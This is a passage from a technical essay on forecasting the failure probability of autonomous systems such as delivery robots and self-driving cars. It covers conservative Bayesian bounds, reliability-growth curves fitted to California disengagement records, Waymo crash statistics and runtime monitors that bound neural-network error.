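Bishop and colleagues give an example in which production speeds up. Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which with k = 5 supports another 600 vehicle-months. That would last the pilot fleet alone ten years. If the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, it lasts only about ten months. If the factory adds three a month for the first year and ten a month afterwards, it lasts more than 15 months. A company can therefore set its pace of expansion by how much warning it wants before the evidence no longer covers its fleet.

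They suggest a similar calculation for the first test cars on public roads. If decision makers are 80% confident that the accident rate is at most one in 100 million kilometres, and require a 90% chance of no mishap during testing, then k = 3. One car that drives for a month without a mishap justifies running three cars the next month, and the company might then run nine in the third. After the third month, the cars have accumulated 13 vehicle-months, which justify 39 more, or 4.3 months for a fleet of nine.

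Rushby, in *Indefeasible Assurance*, uses Strigini and Povyakalo's model to interpret aircraft certification. A new airliner type enters service with only a few planes, and flight tests can support confidence in their first six months. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with more planes flying, and the authorities can ground the fleet if something goes wrong. On this reading, certification works even though nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ in advance. But the argument depends on starting with more than 90% confidence that the software has no relevant faults, and Rushby asks how to assign a probability to the arguments for that.

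### From 275 million to 69 million miles

The best-known result for self-driving cars concerns a slightly different question: how many miles without a death would give 95% posterior confidence that a car is at least as safe as the average human driver. Zhao and colleagues assumed that, before road testing, an assessor was 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers. They found that 69 million miles would then be enough, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which uses only the driving record.

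Most of the reduction in miles comes from the prior confidence. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the car's death rate is exactly a hundredth of the human rate and a 10% chance that it is just above the human rate, which is the unsafe rate that a record without deaths is least able to rule out. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1. Each mile without a death multiplies the odds by slightly more than one, and 69 million such miles roughly double them.

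An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts from odds of 1 to 9 and needs 476 million miles, far more than the record-only method requires. The two methods require the same mileage when prior confidence is close to 50%. The record-only method requires the same mileage whatever the prior evidence, while conservative inference requires less when that evidence is strong and more when it is weak. Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify such strong prior beliefs for self-driving cars is still an unsolved problem.

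The robot's log is long enough for the method to support more modest targets. If its operator has 90% confidence that the robot fails at most once in 10,000 hours, about 830 hours without failure give 95% confidence that it fails at most once in 1,000 hours. The record-only method needs 3,000 hours for the same bound, far more than the log contains. But the method cannot support a bound below one failure in 10,000 hours, however long the log becomes, because the prior does not specify how the 90% is distributed below that value.

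### Can a learned system have any chance of being perfect?

One objection is that P should be zero or negligible for a system built on machine learning, because a neural network that recognises pedestrians, for example, will misclassify some of them. Bishop and colleagues, who developed the method, accept this. They consider a substantial probability of q = 0 plausible for very simple systems but not, in general, for the control functions of self-driving cars.

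One reply replaces zero with a small bound. The assessor states a confidence P that the failure rate is at most some low value λ_S, and Bishop and colleagues call a system that meets such a bound "effectively" fault-free. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives 80% confidence in a rate below 10⁻³ as an example of a belief that experience with similar projects could support. The worst case now puts P at exactly λ_S. The short-horizon derivation goes through almost unchanged, and for a horizon of t hours it gives

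probability of failure ≤ λ_S·t + k · W((1 − P)/(eP))

If the robot's assessor is 50% confident that it fails at most once in 10,000 hours, the two terms for the next hour are 0.0001 and 0.00028, and the guarantee is 0.9996. If the assessor is instead 90% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000 hours, the guarantee is 0.999. The formula also agrees with a published example. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculated in 2024 that, with 80% confidence in q ≤ 10⁻⁵, about 1,000 accident-free demands reduce the worst-case risk on the next demand to 10⁻⁴. The formula gives 940 demands for the same case.

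For the next hour, the objection matters much less, because one need only believe that the robot has a fair chance of being reasonably good, not that it is perfect. The forecast is weaker over longer periods, because it can never be better than if the failure rate were exactly λ_S. If λ_S is one failure in 10,000 hours, the guaranteed probability of no failure in the next 1,000 hours stays below 0.905 even after a million hours without failure. Bishop and colleagues call such a forecast neither useful nor credible. They propose continuing to collect other evidence, such as further simulation and verification, that justifies a lower λ_S or a higher P.

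Assessors can also add a backup claim about how bad the system could be if the main claim is wrong. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per flight, while the other 10% have 10⁻². A passenger on a new model would accept a risk of about one in a thousand, and evidence that even the bad models are no worse than 10⁻⁴ would reduce it a hundredfold. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2025), in *Doubt in Safety Claims is Inevitable*, likewise find that fallback arguments for even modest levels of safety improve the bounds in early operation. This benefit fades as failure-free operation accumulates. With P = 0.9, evidence that the robot fails at most once in 100 hours stops improving the next-hour guarantee after about 104 hours without failure, because higher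 failure rates are by then too improbable to affect it.

Another reply is to make the claim about a simpler component. Many self-driving vehicles have a safety monitor, a separate subsystem that checks for violations of fixed safety rules and can take emergency action. For example, the monitor may brake when a laser scanner detects an obstacle approaching too fast. This function is simple in principle, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods. If the monitor prevents every dangerous failure of the learned part, a high P for the monitor supports a high P for the vehicle.

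Bishop and colleagues find this plausible for a few vehicles with narrow tasks in a controlled place, such as a mine or a factory. City traffic is much harder, because dangerous situations can be difficult to detect and braking does not resolve all of them. A monitor that brakes too readily also slows the vehicle, so manufacturers have to trade safety against performance. A pavement robot is somewhere between the two, because it moves slowly and can usually stop safely but meets children, dogs and cyclists.

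A monitor that stops the robot in front of every doubtful obstacle will prevent some collisions by leaving the robot stranded, which the operator also counts as a failure. Although the monitor can support confidence that the robot won't hit anyone, it may well reduce confidence that the next hour will pass without failure.

This suggests counting only severe failures, as Strigini and Povyakalo do when they define faults as those that would violate safety requirements. A learned perception system can make thousands of harmless errors and still have a reasonable chance of never causing a serious injury. Bishop and colleagues narrow the claim further to mishaps caused by the design of the self-driving function, excluding those caused by broken hardware or other drivers' recklessness. Each exclusion makes a substantial P easier to defend, but the forecast then covers fewer kinds of failure. An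 operator who promises customers an hour of uninterrupted service needs a separate estimate for the excluded failures.

None of these replies gives a value for P. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest that a company could estimate it from a series of similar products, built by the same process, in which no faults were found, or from the share of faults its verification usually catches. In both cases the company can never be certain that a past product had no faults, and few organisations have collected the necessary data. Confident developers have also been badly wrong. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. A record of how often such safety claims failed, and by how much, would be a better basis for P than an expert's impression of one product.

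### More detailed beliefs, and what one failure does

An assessor may be able to justify a probability for each of several ranges of q, such as below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) solves the problem for any number of ranges. The solution shows where within each range the probability would most reduce the forecast chance of running without failure. As the ranges become finer, the result approaches an ordinary Bayesian forecast with a complete prior.

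They use this to examine the uniform prior, the version of the flat prior for demands. Under that prior, 4,602 demands without failure support a 99% chance of completing the next 46. They then keep only the probabilities that the prior gives to the three ranges above and assume the worst within each. The same 99% chance now requires 46,861 demands without failure. The exact shape of the curve within the ranges had therefore removed around nine-tenths of the required testing, and few assessors could defend that shape. However, the example overstates the difficulty for a real product. A uniform prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that q is below 10⁻⁴, and an assessor with so little confidence would be unlikely to put a safety-critical system into service.

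Their analysis also confirms that a prior is conservative only for a particular question. For P = 0.9, the worst failure rate is about one failure in 960 hours when the question concerns the robot's next hour, but one in 2,700 hours when it concerns the next 5,000 hours. An operator who reuses the first prior for the second question may get too optimistic an answer. The method does not protect against errors outside the prior. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs which omit the type of failure can make a supposedly conservative claim dangerously optimistic. The basic formula also assumes independent demands and unchanged conditions, though *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the approach to systems that move to conditions thought to be no worse.

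The basic argument no longer works if the robot has failed even once. A robot that has failed is certainly not free of faults, so the probability that its failure rate is zero drops from P to zero. The assessor has not specified how the remaining 1 − P is distributed over other failure rates, so the worst case is a robot that fails almost all the time. The guaranteed probability of surviving any future period is then zero, even if the failure came after a million hours without one.

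Strigini and Povyakalo argue that this fragility accurately reflects how people treat critical products. When a system with a reputation for being practically immune to design faults fails, its operators normally take it out of service and look for the cause. That is a sensible reaction if the robot injures a pedestrian in its first thousand hours, but a poor one for a large fleet that has operated for years, because even an acceptably safe vehicle will eventually have an accident. If the true failure probability is exactly the permitted 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, a fleet has about a 10% chance of an accident within 10 million kilometres and a 50% chance within 70 million.

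Salako and Muhammad (2025) show that the guarantee can still hold after a failure if the assessor has divided the possible values into at least three ranges, or at least four if perfection is one of those values. The assessor must state, before the failure happens, a justified belief that the system is very reliable but not perfect.

The operator will usually want to repair the robot before sending it out again. The repaired robot is a new product and needs a new prior. With conventional software, engineers may be able to find the fault and argue that they have removed it. Bishop and colleagues warn that engineers cannot assume a repair lowers the failure probability of a learned system or a very complex conventional one. The probability may go up and down from one version to the next.

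## Modelling a failure rate that changes over time

A single failure can invalidate an argument that assumes a system has no faults, but many reliability statisticians expect failures from the outset. Deployed AI systems often fail, recover and carry on, so their logs contain a series of failures at known times. Hong and colleagues treat these as recurrent events, which they consider the main kind of data that software failures produce. Constant-rate methods don't use the timing of failures. For two robots with the same total running time, they give the same forecast whether the robot failed ten times in its first week and never again or failed ten times last week, although the second robot seems more likely to fail soon.

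### From failure times to a forecast

Let Λ(t) be the number of failures expected in the first t hours of operation. Its slope at time t is the failure rate at that moment, λ(t). Statisticians usually model recurrent failures as a nonhomogeneous Poisson process, in which the number of failures between hours s and t follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ(t) − Λ(s). The model also takes the numbers in separate periods to be independent, which would be wrong if failures came in clusters. The probability of no failure in the next h hours is then

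exp(−[Λ(t + h) − Λ(t)])

With a constant rate, Λ(t) = λt and the formula reduces to exp(−λh).

Suppose the operator also has the log of an earlier version of the robot, which failed 10 times in 1,000 hours. Five failures came in the first 250 hours and five in the remaining 750, and a curve proportional to √t fits the cumulative count well. Since Λ(1,000) must equal 10, the curve is Λ(t) = 10√(t/1,000). Its slope at 1,000 hours is 0.005 failures per hour, half the average rate of 0.01. Over the next 24 hours the expected number of failures is 10(√1.024 − 1), or 0.119, so the probability of no failures is 0.89. An operator who used the average rate would get 0.79.

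The square root is one case of the power law, Λ(t) = (t/η)^β. The failure rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β is 1 and rises if β is above 1. At the end of the record, the rate is β times the average rate, so the forecast depends on β, which the operator has estimated from ten failures. If the best estimate is 0.5, the exact 95% interval for β runs from 0.24 to 0.85. That interval excludes a constant rate, but it still allows a 24-hour forecast between 0.81 and 0.94. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the number of failures, which could by chance have been seven or fourteen.

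### Choosing a curve

Software engineers favour curves that they call reliability growth models because they expect testing and repair to make failures rarer. Here t is the time since the start of the record, and the θs are constants that the analyst estimates from the failure times.

| Curve | Expected failures by time t | Behaviour of the rate | Expected failures if the system ran forever |
|---|---|---|---|
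| Musa–Okumoto | ln(1 + θ₁θ₂t)/θ₁ | starts at θ₂ and falls ever more slowly | unlimited |
| Weibull | θ₁[1 − exp(−θ₂t^θ₃)] | falls throughout if θ₃ is at most 1, otherwise rises first | θ₁ |
| Gompertz | θ₁(θ₃^(θ₂^t) − θ₃) | may rise before it falls | θ₁(1 − θ₃) |

In the Musa–Okumoto model, the failure rate is θ₂ exp(−θ₁Λ), where Λ is the expected number of failures so far, so each expected failure lowers the rate by the same percentage. The Weibull and Gompertz curves level off, as if the program had a limited number of faults and engineers eventually removed them all.

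That assumption suits conventional software better than machine learning. Hong and colleagues point out that an AI algorithm may contain errors that can't be removed, in which case its reliability will not approach 1 however long it is tested. As a remedy, they cite Bastani and Chen's 1990 proposal to add a constant failure rate to a falling one. For the earlier robot, suppose that 0.003 of the present 0.005 failures per hour can never be removed and the rest keeps falling as before. The forecast probability of running for the next hour without failure is 0.995 with or without the constant rate. After 10,000 hours of operation, however, the hourly failure risk would be 0.0016 under the original model and 0.0036 with the constant rate included. An operator who refits the model regularly and forecasts only a day ahead can mostly ignore the difference.

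With a spline, the analyst doesn't have to choose a single formula. The spline is a weighted sum of several smooth curves, each of which starts at zero and never falls. Because the weights are zero or more, the sum never falls either, and it can follow almost any pattern of failures. The estimate is less certain than one from a single formula, particularly for the slope at the end of the record. The forecast depends on that slope, which is estimated from a few recent failures.

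### The robot's next hour

The current version's log contains no failure times to fit a model to, so the operator has to use some information from the earlier version, and the forecast depends heavily on which information they choose.

| Assumption | Next hour | Next 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One constant rate for both versions | 0.995 | 0.89 |
| One power law for both versions | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| New version only, constant rate, flat prior | 0.999 | 0.977 |
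| New version only, √t curve, flat prior on its height | 0.9995 | 0.988 |

The estimate in the second row assumes that the software update was one more step in a steady improvement. Ten failures in 2,000 hours, all in the first half, give an exponent of 0.37 and a current failure rate of 0.0019 per hour. The estimate in the last row assumes that the update produced a new robot whose failures will become less frequent in the same way as the old one's. The probability of surviving h more hours after T hours without failure is then (T/(T + h))^β, with β = 0.5.

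The same two logs therefore give a risk for the next hour of anywhere from 1 in 200 to 1 in 2,000. Engineers who can name the faults they removed can argue for the lower risk figures. If the update was routine, a 0.998 probability of running without failure is easier to defend.

### Disengagements in California, 2017 to 2019

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, fitted these curves to the 2017–2019 California test records. California requires companies that test self-driving cars with a human in the driver's seat to report every disengagement, which is when the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology fails or the driver has to take over for safety. From December 2017 the reports included exact dates, which made it possible to model when disengagements happened. The cars' software is long out of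 date, but few operators have published comparable records of dated events and mileage.

| Company | Cars | Miles driven | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Best of the three formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | Gompertz |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | Musa–Okumoto |

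The model treats calendar time and mileage separately. Car i's expected number of disengagements on day t is λ₀(t) × x_i(t), where λ₀(t) is the company's rate per 1,000 miles on that day and x_i(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles. The companies reported mileage by month, so the analysts divided each month's total evenly among its days.

Cruise's fitted rate fell from about 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles to about 0.05. At the end of the study, the probability that a Cruise car would cover its next 1,000 miles without a disengagement was about 0.95. The two-year average rate would have given 0.89. Zoox's rate stayed flat at about 0.6, and its Musa–Okumoto curve was a straight line, which is the constant-rate model.

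The choice of formula was less clear-cut than the table suggests. Hong and colleagues ranked the curves by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters; lower scores are better. For Waymo, the Gompertz curve scored 2,769.70 and the Musa–Okumoto curve 2,769.78, almost a tie, but the two curves describe different histories. Musa–Okumoto rates can never rise, whereas the published Gompertz parameters imply that Waymo's rate rose from about 0.08 to 0.09 over the first eight months and then fell to just under 0.06.

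Pony AI appears to have improved the most, from 10 disengagements per 1,000 miles to 0.1, but the evidence for its improvement is the weakest. All the events in its first 200 days came from two cars that drove about ten miles a day. None of the three formulas fit its record well, and the spline scored far better.

Hong and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the true curve. The Gompertz formula gave more accurate estimates than the spline when its shape matched that curve, but when it didn't, adding cars hardly reduced the formula's error. The confidence bands around the spline, which they used to test the formulas, were too narrow in the smaller simulated fleets and became reasonably accurate only above about 200 cars, a number that only Cruise had among the four companies.

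### The 2026 reanalysis

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues published a simpler analysis of the same 479 disengagements. An operator could repeat it with monthly totals. For each company, the expected number of disengagements in month t is that month's mileage multiplied by exp(α + βt), so the rate per mile is multiplied by e^β each month.

Pan and colleagues then checked whether the monthly counts varied more than expected under a Poisson process, in which the variance of a count equals its mean. Under such a process, a month with nine expected disengagements will typically have between six and twelve. For each month, they divided the squared difference between the actual and expected counts by the expected count, then averaged the results with a small adjustment for the fitted parameters. If the counts follow a Poisson process, this average, φ, should be close to 1.

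| Company | φ | Change in rate per month | 95% interval after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2.03 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 1.09 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 2.99 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 1.12 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo's counts had about twice the expected variance and Pony AI's three times. To correct for this, Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error by √φ, which raised Waymo's from 0.011 to 0.016, against an estimated β of −0.021. Waymo's decline had looked weak but fairly credible before the correction, but they could no longer distinguish it from no change. They recommend that Waymo's analysts keep monitoring instead of reporting progress. Cruise and Pony AI still show clear improvement.

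The earlier study listed Waymo among the companies whose cars were improving. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that assumes a constant percentage change averages a rise in the failure rate and a later fall into a weak decline. There is too little data to show whether the rise was real. Pan and colleagues add that their correction widens the intervals but does not explain the extra variation, which could come from changes in routes or the mix of cars, or from months in which failures clustered.

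This uncertainty affects an operator mainly by making today's rate harder to estimate. A change of 2% a month has a negligible effect within the next hour. But extended over a year, Waymo's corrected interval runs from a near halving of the rate to a 13% rise.

### Why a disengagement is not a crash

A disengagement depends on the test driver as well as the car. If a company tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, it will record more disengagements even if its cars are no worse. If a driver misses a hazard and the car gets through by luck, no disengagement is recorded. Pan and colleagues therefore call the disengagement a surrogate that misses dangerous behaviour when nobody takes over, and they advise against pooling disengagements with collisions unless the analyst also models severity.

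Hong and colleagues used disengagements because responsibility for a collision is often hard to establish. Disengagements are also much more common than collisions. Waymo's test cars had 83 disengagements per million miles in that period, while its driverless cars have had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The ratio of these numbers can't be used to convert one rate into the other, because the software, the streets and the presence of a safety driver all differ.

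If staff can steer the robot remotely, its operator could also count remote takeovers instead of collisions and stranded deliveries, which would give many more events. But a fall in takeovers might mean only that the staff had become more relaxed, so the operator would need separate evidence that takeovers and failures rise and fall together.

### Checking forecasts against what happened next

A model that fits past failures closely may still forecast badly. In *Evaluation of Competing Software Reliability Predictions* (1986), Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood judged models by the forecasts they would have made at the time. After each failure, the analyst fits the model to the data so far, predicts the time of the next failure, and compares the prediction with the actual time. They applied this method to several sets of software failure data and found no model that was reliably best, so an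 operator has to repeat the comparison for each system.

An analyst can compare two models by their prequential likelihood (from "predictive" and "sequential"). This is the product of the probabilities or probability densities that a model gave to each outcome before it happened. The model with the larger product has forecast better.

The robot's two versions are a small example, if the operator treats them as one continuing process. After 10 failures in the first 1,000 hours, a constant rate predicts 10 more in the next 1,000 hours and gives a clean record a probability of 0.000045. The √t curve predicts 4.1 failures and a probability of 0.016. The clean record that followed was therefore about 350 times as likely under the √t curve. But 0.016 is still low, so the √t curve probably overestimated the failures too. With an exponent of 0.24, at the low end of the interval, the probability would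 have been 0.16, so uncertainty about the exponent partly explains why the clean record seemed so unlikely.

Because the prequential likelihood only ranks models, Abdel-Ghaly and colleagues also used the u-plot, which tests whether a model's probabilities are right. For each failure, u is the probability the model had given to a failure by that time. If the forecasts are accurate, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% of them below 0.1 and half below 0.5. The analyst plots the share of values below each level and looks for departures from the diagonal. If 30% of the values lie below 0.1, failures have been arriving much sooner than predicted and the model is too optimistic. A model that was optimistic early and pessimistic later can still produce a good u-plot, so the analyst also needs to check the order of the errors.

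Recalibration uses the same plot to correct later forecasts. If 30% of past failures happened by the time the model had given a 10% probability of failure, the analyst changes the next forecast of 10% to 30%. The method assumes the model will keep making the same kind of error. It also needs enough failures to draw the plot, and this robot has none.

### How long it takes to check a claim of 0.999

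An operator who gives each hour a 0.999 probability of passing without failure expects one failure in 1,000 hours. If none occurs, the prequential likelihood is 0.999^1,000, or 0.37. For an hourly forecast of 0.998, it would be 0.998^1,000, or 0.14. After 1,000 clean hours, the likelihood ratio is therefore only 2.7 to 1 in favour of the first forecast, even though the second implies twice the risk of failure. Another 2,000 clean hours would raise the ratio to 20 to 1.

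A test that could show the claim to be wrong takes longer. Suppose the operator runs the robot for 9,000 hours, just over a year of continuous work for a single robot, and rejects the claim if there are 15 or more failures. If the claimed figure of 0.999 is correct, the expected number of failures is 9 and the operator wrongly rejects the claim about 4% of the time. If the true figure is 0.998, the expected number is 18 and the operator rejects the claim about 79% of the time.

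Min, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, describe a planning method based on disengagement data that balances these two errors against testing time. It gives most weight to the consumer's risk, the risk of accepting a system that should have failed the test. A hundred identical robots could complete the 9,000 hours in less than four days, but those hours count only if the robots face the streets and weather that the claim covers.

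### A fleet with many events

Waymo's driverless fleet now has enough crashes that a forecast can be tested within a few months. Its published percentages imply about 156 crashes with a reported injury in 220.6 million miles up to the March 2026 update, and 183 in 271.3 million miles up to June. An analyst who assumed a constant rate based on the March record would have predicted 36 injury crashes over the next 50.7 million miles, with a 95% range of roughly 23 to 49. There were 27, assuming that Waymo did not reclassify older crashes.

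The previous quarter gives a similar result. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its analysis with the March figures, so a fair comparison has to exclude that city. The December 2025 update implies 122 injury crashes in 170.7 million miles. At that rate, we would expect 32 in the next 44.5 million miles, and there were about 29.

Both counts were below the forecast, which could mean that the cars are improving. The rate from April to June was 25% lower than the rate up to March, but the 95% interval runs from 50% lower to 13% higher. Using a separate rate for each city strengthens the case for improvement a little, because it would have predicted 38 crashes instead of 36. Los Angeles, which had Waymo's second-highest injury rate after Atlanta in the March figures, accounted for a growing share of the miles. With 183 events, an analyst can measure the average rate to within about 15% but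 cannot establish a moderate trend.

Waymo pools all its software releases because smaller groups would have less statistical power. Pooling suits its main question of how the service compares with human drivers, but a forecast for tomorrow should give more weight to the current software. The cars drove about 557,000 miles a day between April and June, so the pooled rate gives a 69% chance of a day without an injury crash anywhere in the fleet (95% interval 65% to 72%). The latest quarter alone gives 74% (65% to 82%). The second estimate is more up to date but much less precise, and here the two are close enough that the choice hardly matters.

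The definition of the event matters far more. US regulators require Waymo to report any physical contact with a vehicle, person or object, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 such reports in six months. At the fleet's mileage in the first half of 2026, that would be about eight per million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, tried to count only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the institute's researchers judged that 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rate for Waymo as 1.28 per million miles, based on about 50 million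 miles.

| Event | Per million miles | No event in the fleet's next hour | No event in the fleet's next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported contact | about 8 | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| Crash a person would report to police | 1.28 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Crash with a reported injury | 0.67 | 0.985 | 0.69 |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.011 | 0.9997 | 0.994 |

These figures apply to the whole fleet, which Infobae puts at nearly 4,000 vehicles. An average car therefore drives about 140 miles a day and has a better than 99.99% chance of finishing the day without an injury crash.

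The last row is still difficult to check. Waymo's count of such crashes was three in December 2025, and the next 100 million miles added none. The earlier rate would have produced about 1.8 more on average, with a 17% chance of none, so the lack of new crashes is weak evidence of improvement. The count could also rise later, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" in this category until it obtains the police report.

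The test of the robot's 0.999 claim required enough operation that nine failures would be expected. Waymo's fleet, at its mileage in the second quarter of 2026, would complete an equivalent test in 24 days for injury crashes and in four years for crashes with a serious injury or death.

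## Estimating the risk of the present situation

Waymo's published rates average over every street and hour its cars drove. Such an average suits a forecast for a whole fleet over a day, but it can be far off for one vehicle in the next minute. For the robot that found ice at 2% of kerbs, the average was about 0.0003 failures per kerb. The risk is more than 30 times the average at an icy kerb and a third of the average at a dry one, so an operator who can see the ice should not quote the average.

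Engineers have therefore tried to estimate the failure probability separately for each kind of situation and to recognise which kind the system is in. But each estimate then uses only part of the log.

### Boxes around recorded behaviour

Bensalem and colleagues sketch a monitor that runs beside a neural network and checks each input as it arrives. Engineers first record every decision the network makes, together with either the raw input or its features, the numbers that the network's inner layers compute from the input. They group similar records into clusters and enclose each cluster in a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each number. For each box, they note how many records it contains, which label the network predicted and whether the predictions were right. The monitor accepts the network's output if a new input falls in a box of correct decisions and rejects the output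 if the input falls in a box of incorrect ones.

A computer can quickly check whether a point lies inside a box. *Outside the Box* (2019) used boxes to detect inputs of a kind that never occurred in training. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) considered more flexible shapes but kept boxes, because a monitor must store and search them efficiently while the system runs. Boxes are less precise, however, because one box around two separate clusters also includes the empty space between them. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) gives an example where two boxes work better.

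Bensalem and colleagues want two guarantees from the boxes. The first is an error bound for each box b. With confidence 1 − δ_b, the monitor's verdict is wrong for at most a share ε_b of the inputs that land in b. The second is a coverage bound, which limits how often a future input lands outside all the boxes, where the monitor has no basis for a verdict. Their formula for coverage bounds a slightly different quantity, the probability that the monitor misclassifies an input as inside or outside the confirmed boxes. A forecast needs the coverage bound they describe in prose.

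Both bounds require records that engineers did not use to draw the boxes, because the records used to draw them all lie inside by construction and would make it look as if nothing ever lands outside.

The network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training sets often contain examples that the trained classifier still gets wrong, so familiar inputs can cause errors too. Good coverage is therefore weak evidence about the error rate inside the boxes.

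### Joining the two bounds

The step that Bensalem and colleagues leave for future work is combining these two bounds. A crude version takes one line. Suppose the system acts only on verdicts from the boxes, let p_b be the probability that an input lands in box b, and let p_out be the probability that it lands outside all of them. Then

error probability ≤ Σ p_b ε_b + p_out

This counts every outside input as an error. All the bounds must hold at once, so the chance that the combined claim is wrong can be as large as the sum of the δs.

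The result is valid but weak. Suppose there are 100 boxes with 300 fresh, error-free records in each, and no input lands outside the boxes. To keep the total δ at 5%, each box gets 0.05%, so every ε_b and the combined bound per decision are about 2.5%. This is 250 times weaker than the 0.01% bound from pooling the same 30,000 records.

A poor choice of inequality can loosen the bound much more. Bensalem and colleagues suggest Hoeffding's inequality, among other tools, for bounding the error probability. After n records without an error, it gives an upper limit of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − δ, which shrinks only with the square root of n. With 300 clean records and 95% confidence, the limit is 7%, compared with 1% from the exact formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recommends the same inequality for calculating how many samples are needed to certify a failure bound of 10⁻⁹ at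 99% confidence. Even with no failures, this requires 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples, which would take 73,000 years on a computer that checked a million images a second. The exact bound requires 4.6 billion clean samples, which the same computer could check in under 80 minutes.

Other researchers have combined the two parts, some of them earlier. An uncertainty wrapper is software around a model that reports how likely the current output is to be wrong. The version in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) uses a decision tree to divide inputs by quality and gives each branch an upper error bound. A separate component estimates the chance that the model is outside its intended scope, for example by checking a car's GPS position, and the wrapper combines the two estimates. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) applies the idea to medical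 models with much lower error rates. In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (2023), Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues instead look for a region of inputs in which misclassifications are limited.

These methods assess one decision at a time, whereas *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for agents built on language models, assesses a whole run. It estimates how often an agent moves from one abstract state to another and bounds the error of those estimates for each state, dividing δ among the states as in the calculation above. It then propagates the errors to its estimate of the probability that the run will obey a safety rule. ProbGuard models the agent as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current state, so the states must capture everything in the agent's history that affects its next step.

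### Weighting small regions by their use

A related method starts from an even finer division. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed it, and Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended it. They cut the input space into small cells and write the probability of misclassifying the next input as

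λ = Σ Op_i λ_i

where λ here is a probability per input, Op_i is the probability that an input falls in cell i under the operational profile, and λ_i is the probability of an error within that cell. The average for the icy and dry kerbs is the same sum with two cells.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on points in a square, each with one of two labels. The smallest distance between points with different labels is 0.004013, so they divide the square into 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, and assume that all points in a cell have the same correct label. They fit a smooth density to the recorded points to estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Then they draw random points inside every cell, count the classifier's errors, and add up the weighted results along with their variances.

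The estimate is 0.0049 errors per input. An unweighted average over the cells is lower, at 0.0030, because the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two labels, where inputs are also common. The published 97.5% upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. The published formula gives this bound only if the column labelled as variances lists standard deviations. If it lists variances, the bound should be about 0.0088.

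The classifier's error on ordinary test data was 0.018, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifier is robust. But if the data represent real use, as the method assumes, the test error is also a fair estimate of λ, so a much lower figure needs a better explanation. One possible cause is how the method treats empty cells, which have no recorded point and so no known label. It labels each one by a vote among the classifier's own predictions there, so a classifier that is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell is counted as making no errors in it.

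Images have too many dimensions for a complete grid. For two standard image collections, Dong and colleagues compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate how common it is in that smaller space, and test the classifier on small variations of a random sample of pictures. The final bound accounts only for the uncertainty from choosing that sample, not for errors in the estimated profile, which may be the larger problem for an operator whose log contains few unusual scenes.

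### From one decision to one hour

All these figures are per decision, and the operator wants one per hour. A system that makes 10 decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If every error counts as a failure, a 0.999 chance of a clean hour requires

(1 − q)^36,000 ≥ 0.999, so q ≤ 2.8 × 10⁻⁸

At 95% confidence, the rule of three requires about 108 million consecutive correct decisions, which take 3,000 hours. The hourly calculation required the same 3,000 hours, because counting decisions instead of hours multiplies the sample by 36,000 but also makes the target 36,000 times stricter. The formula also treats consecutive decisions as independent, although a camera records almost the same picture ten times a second.

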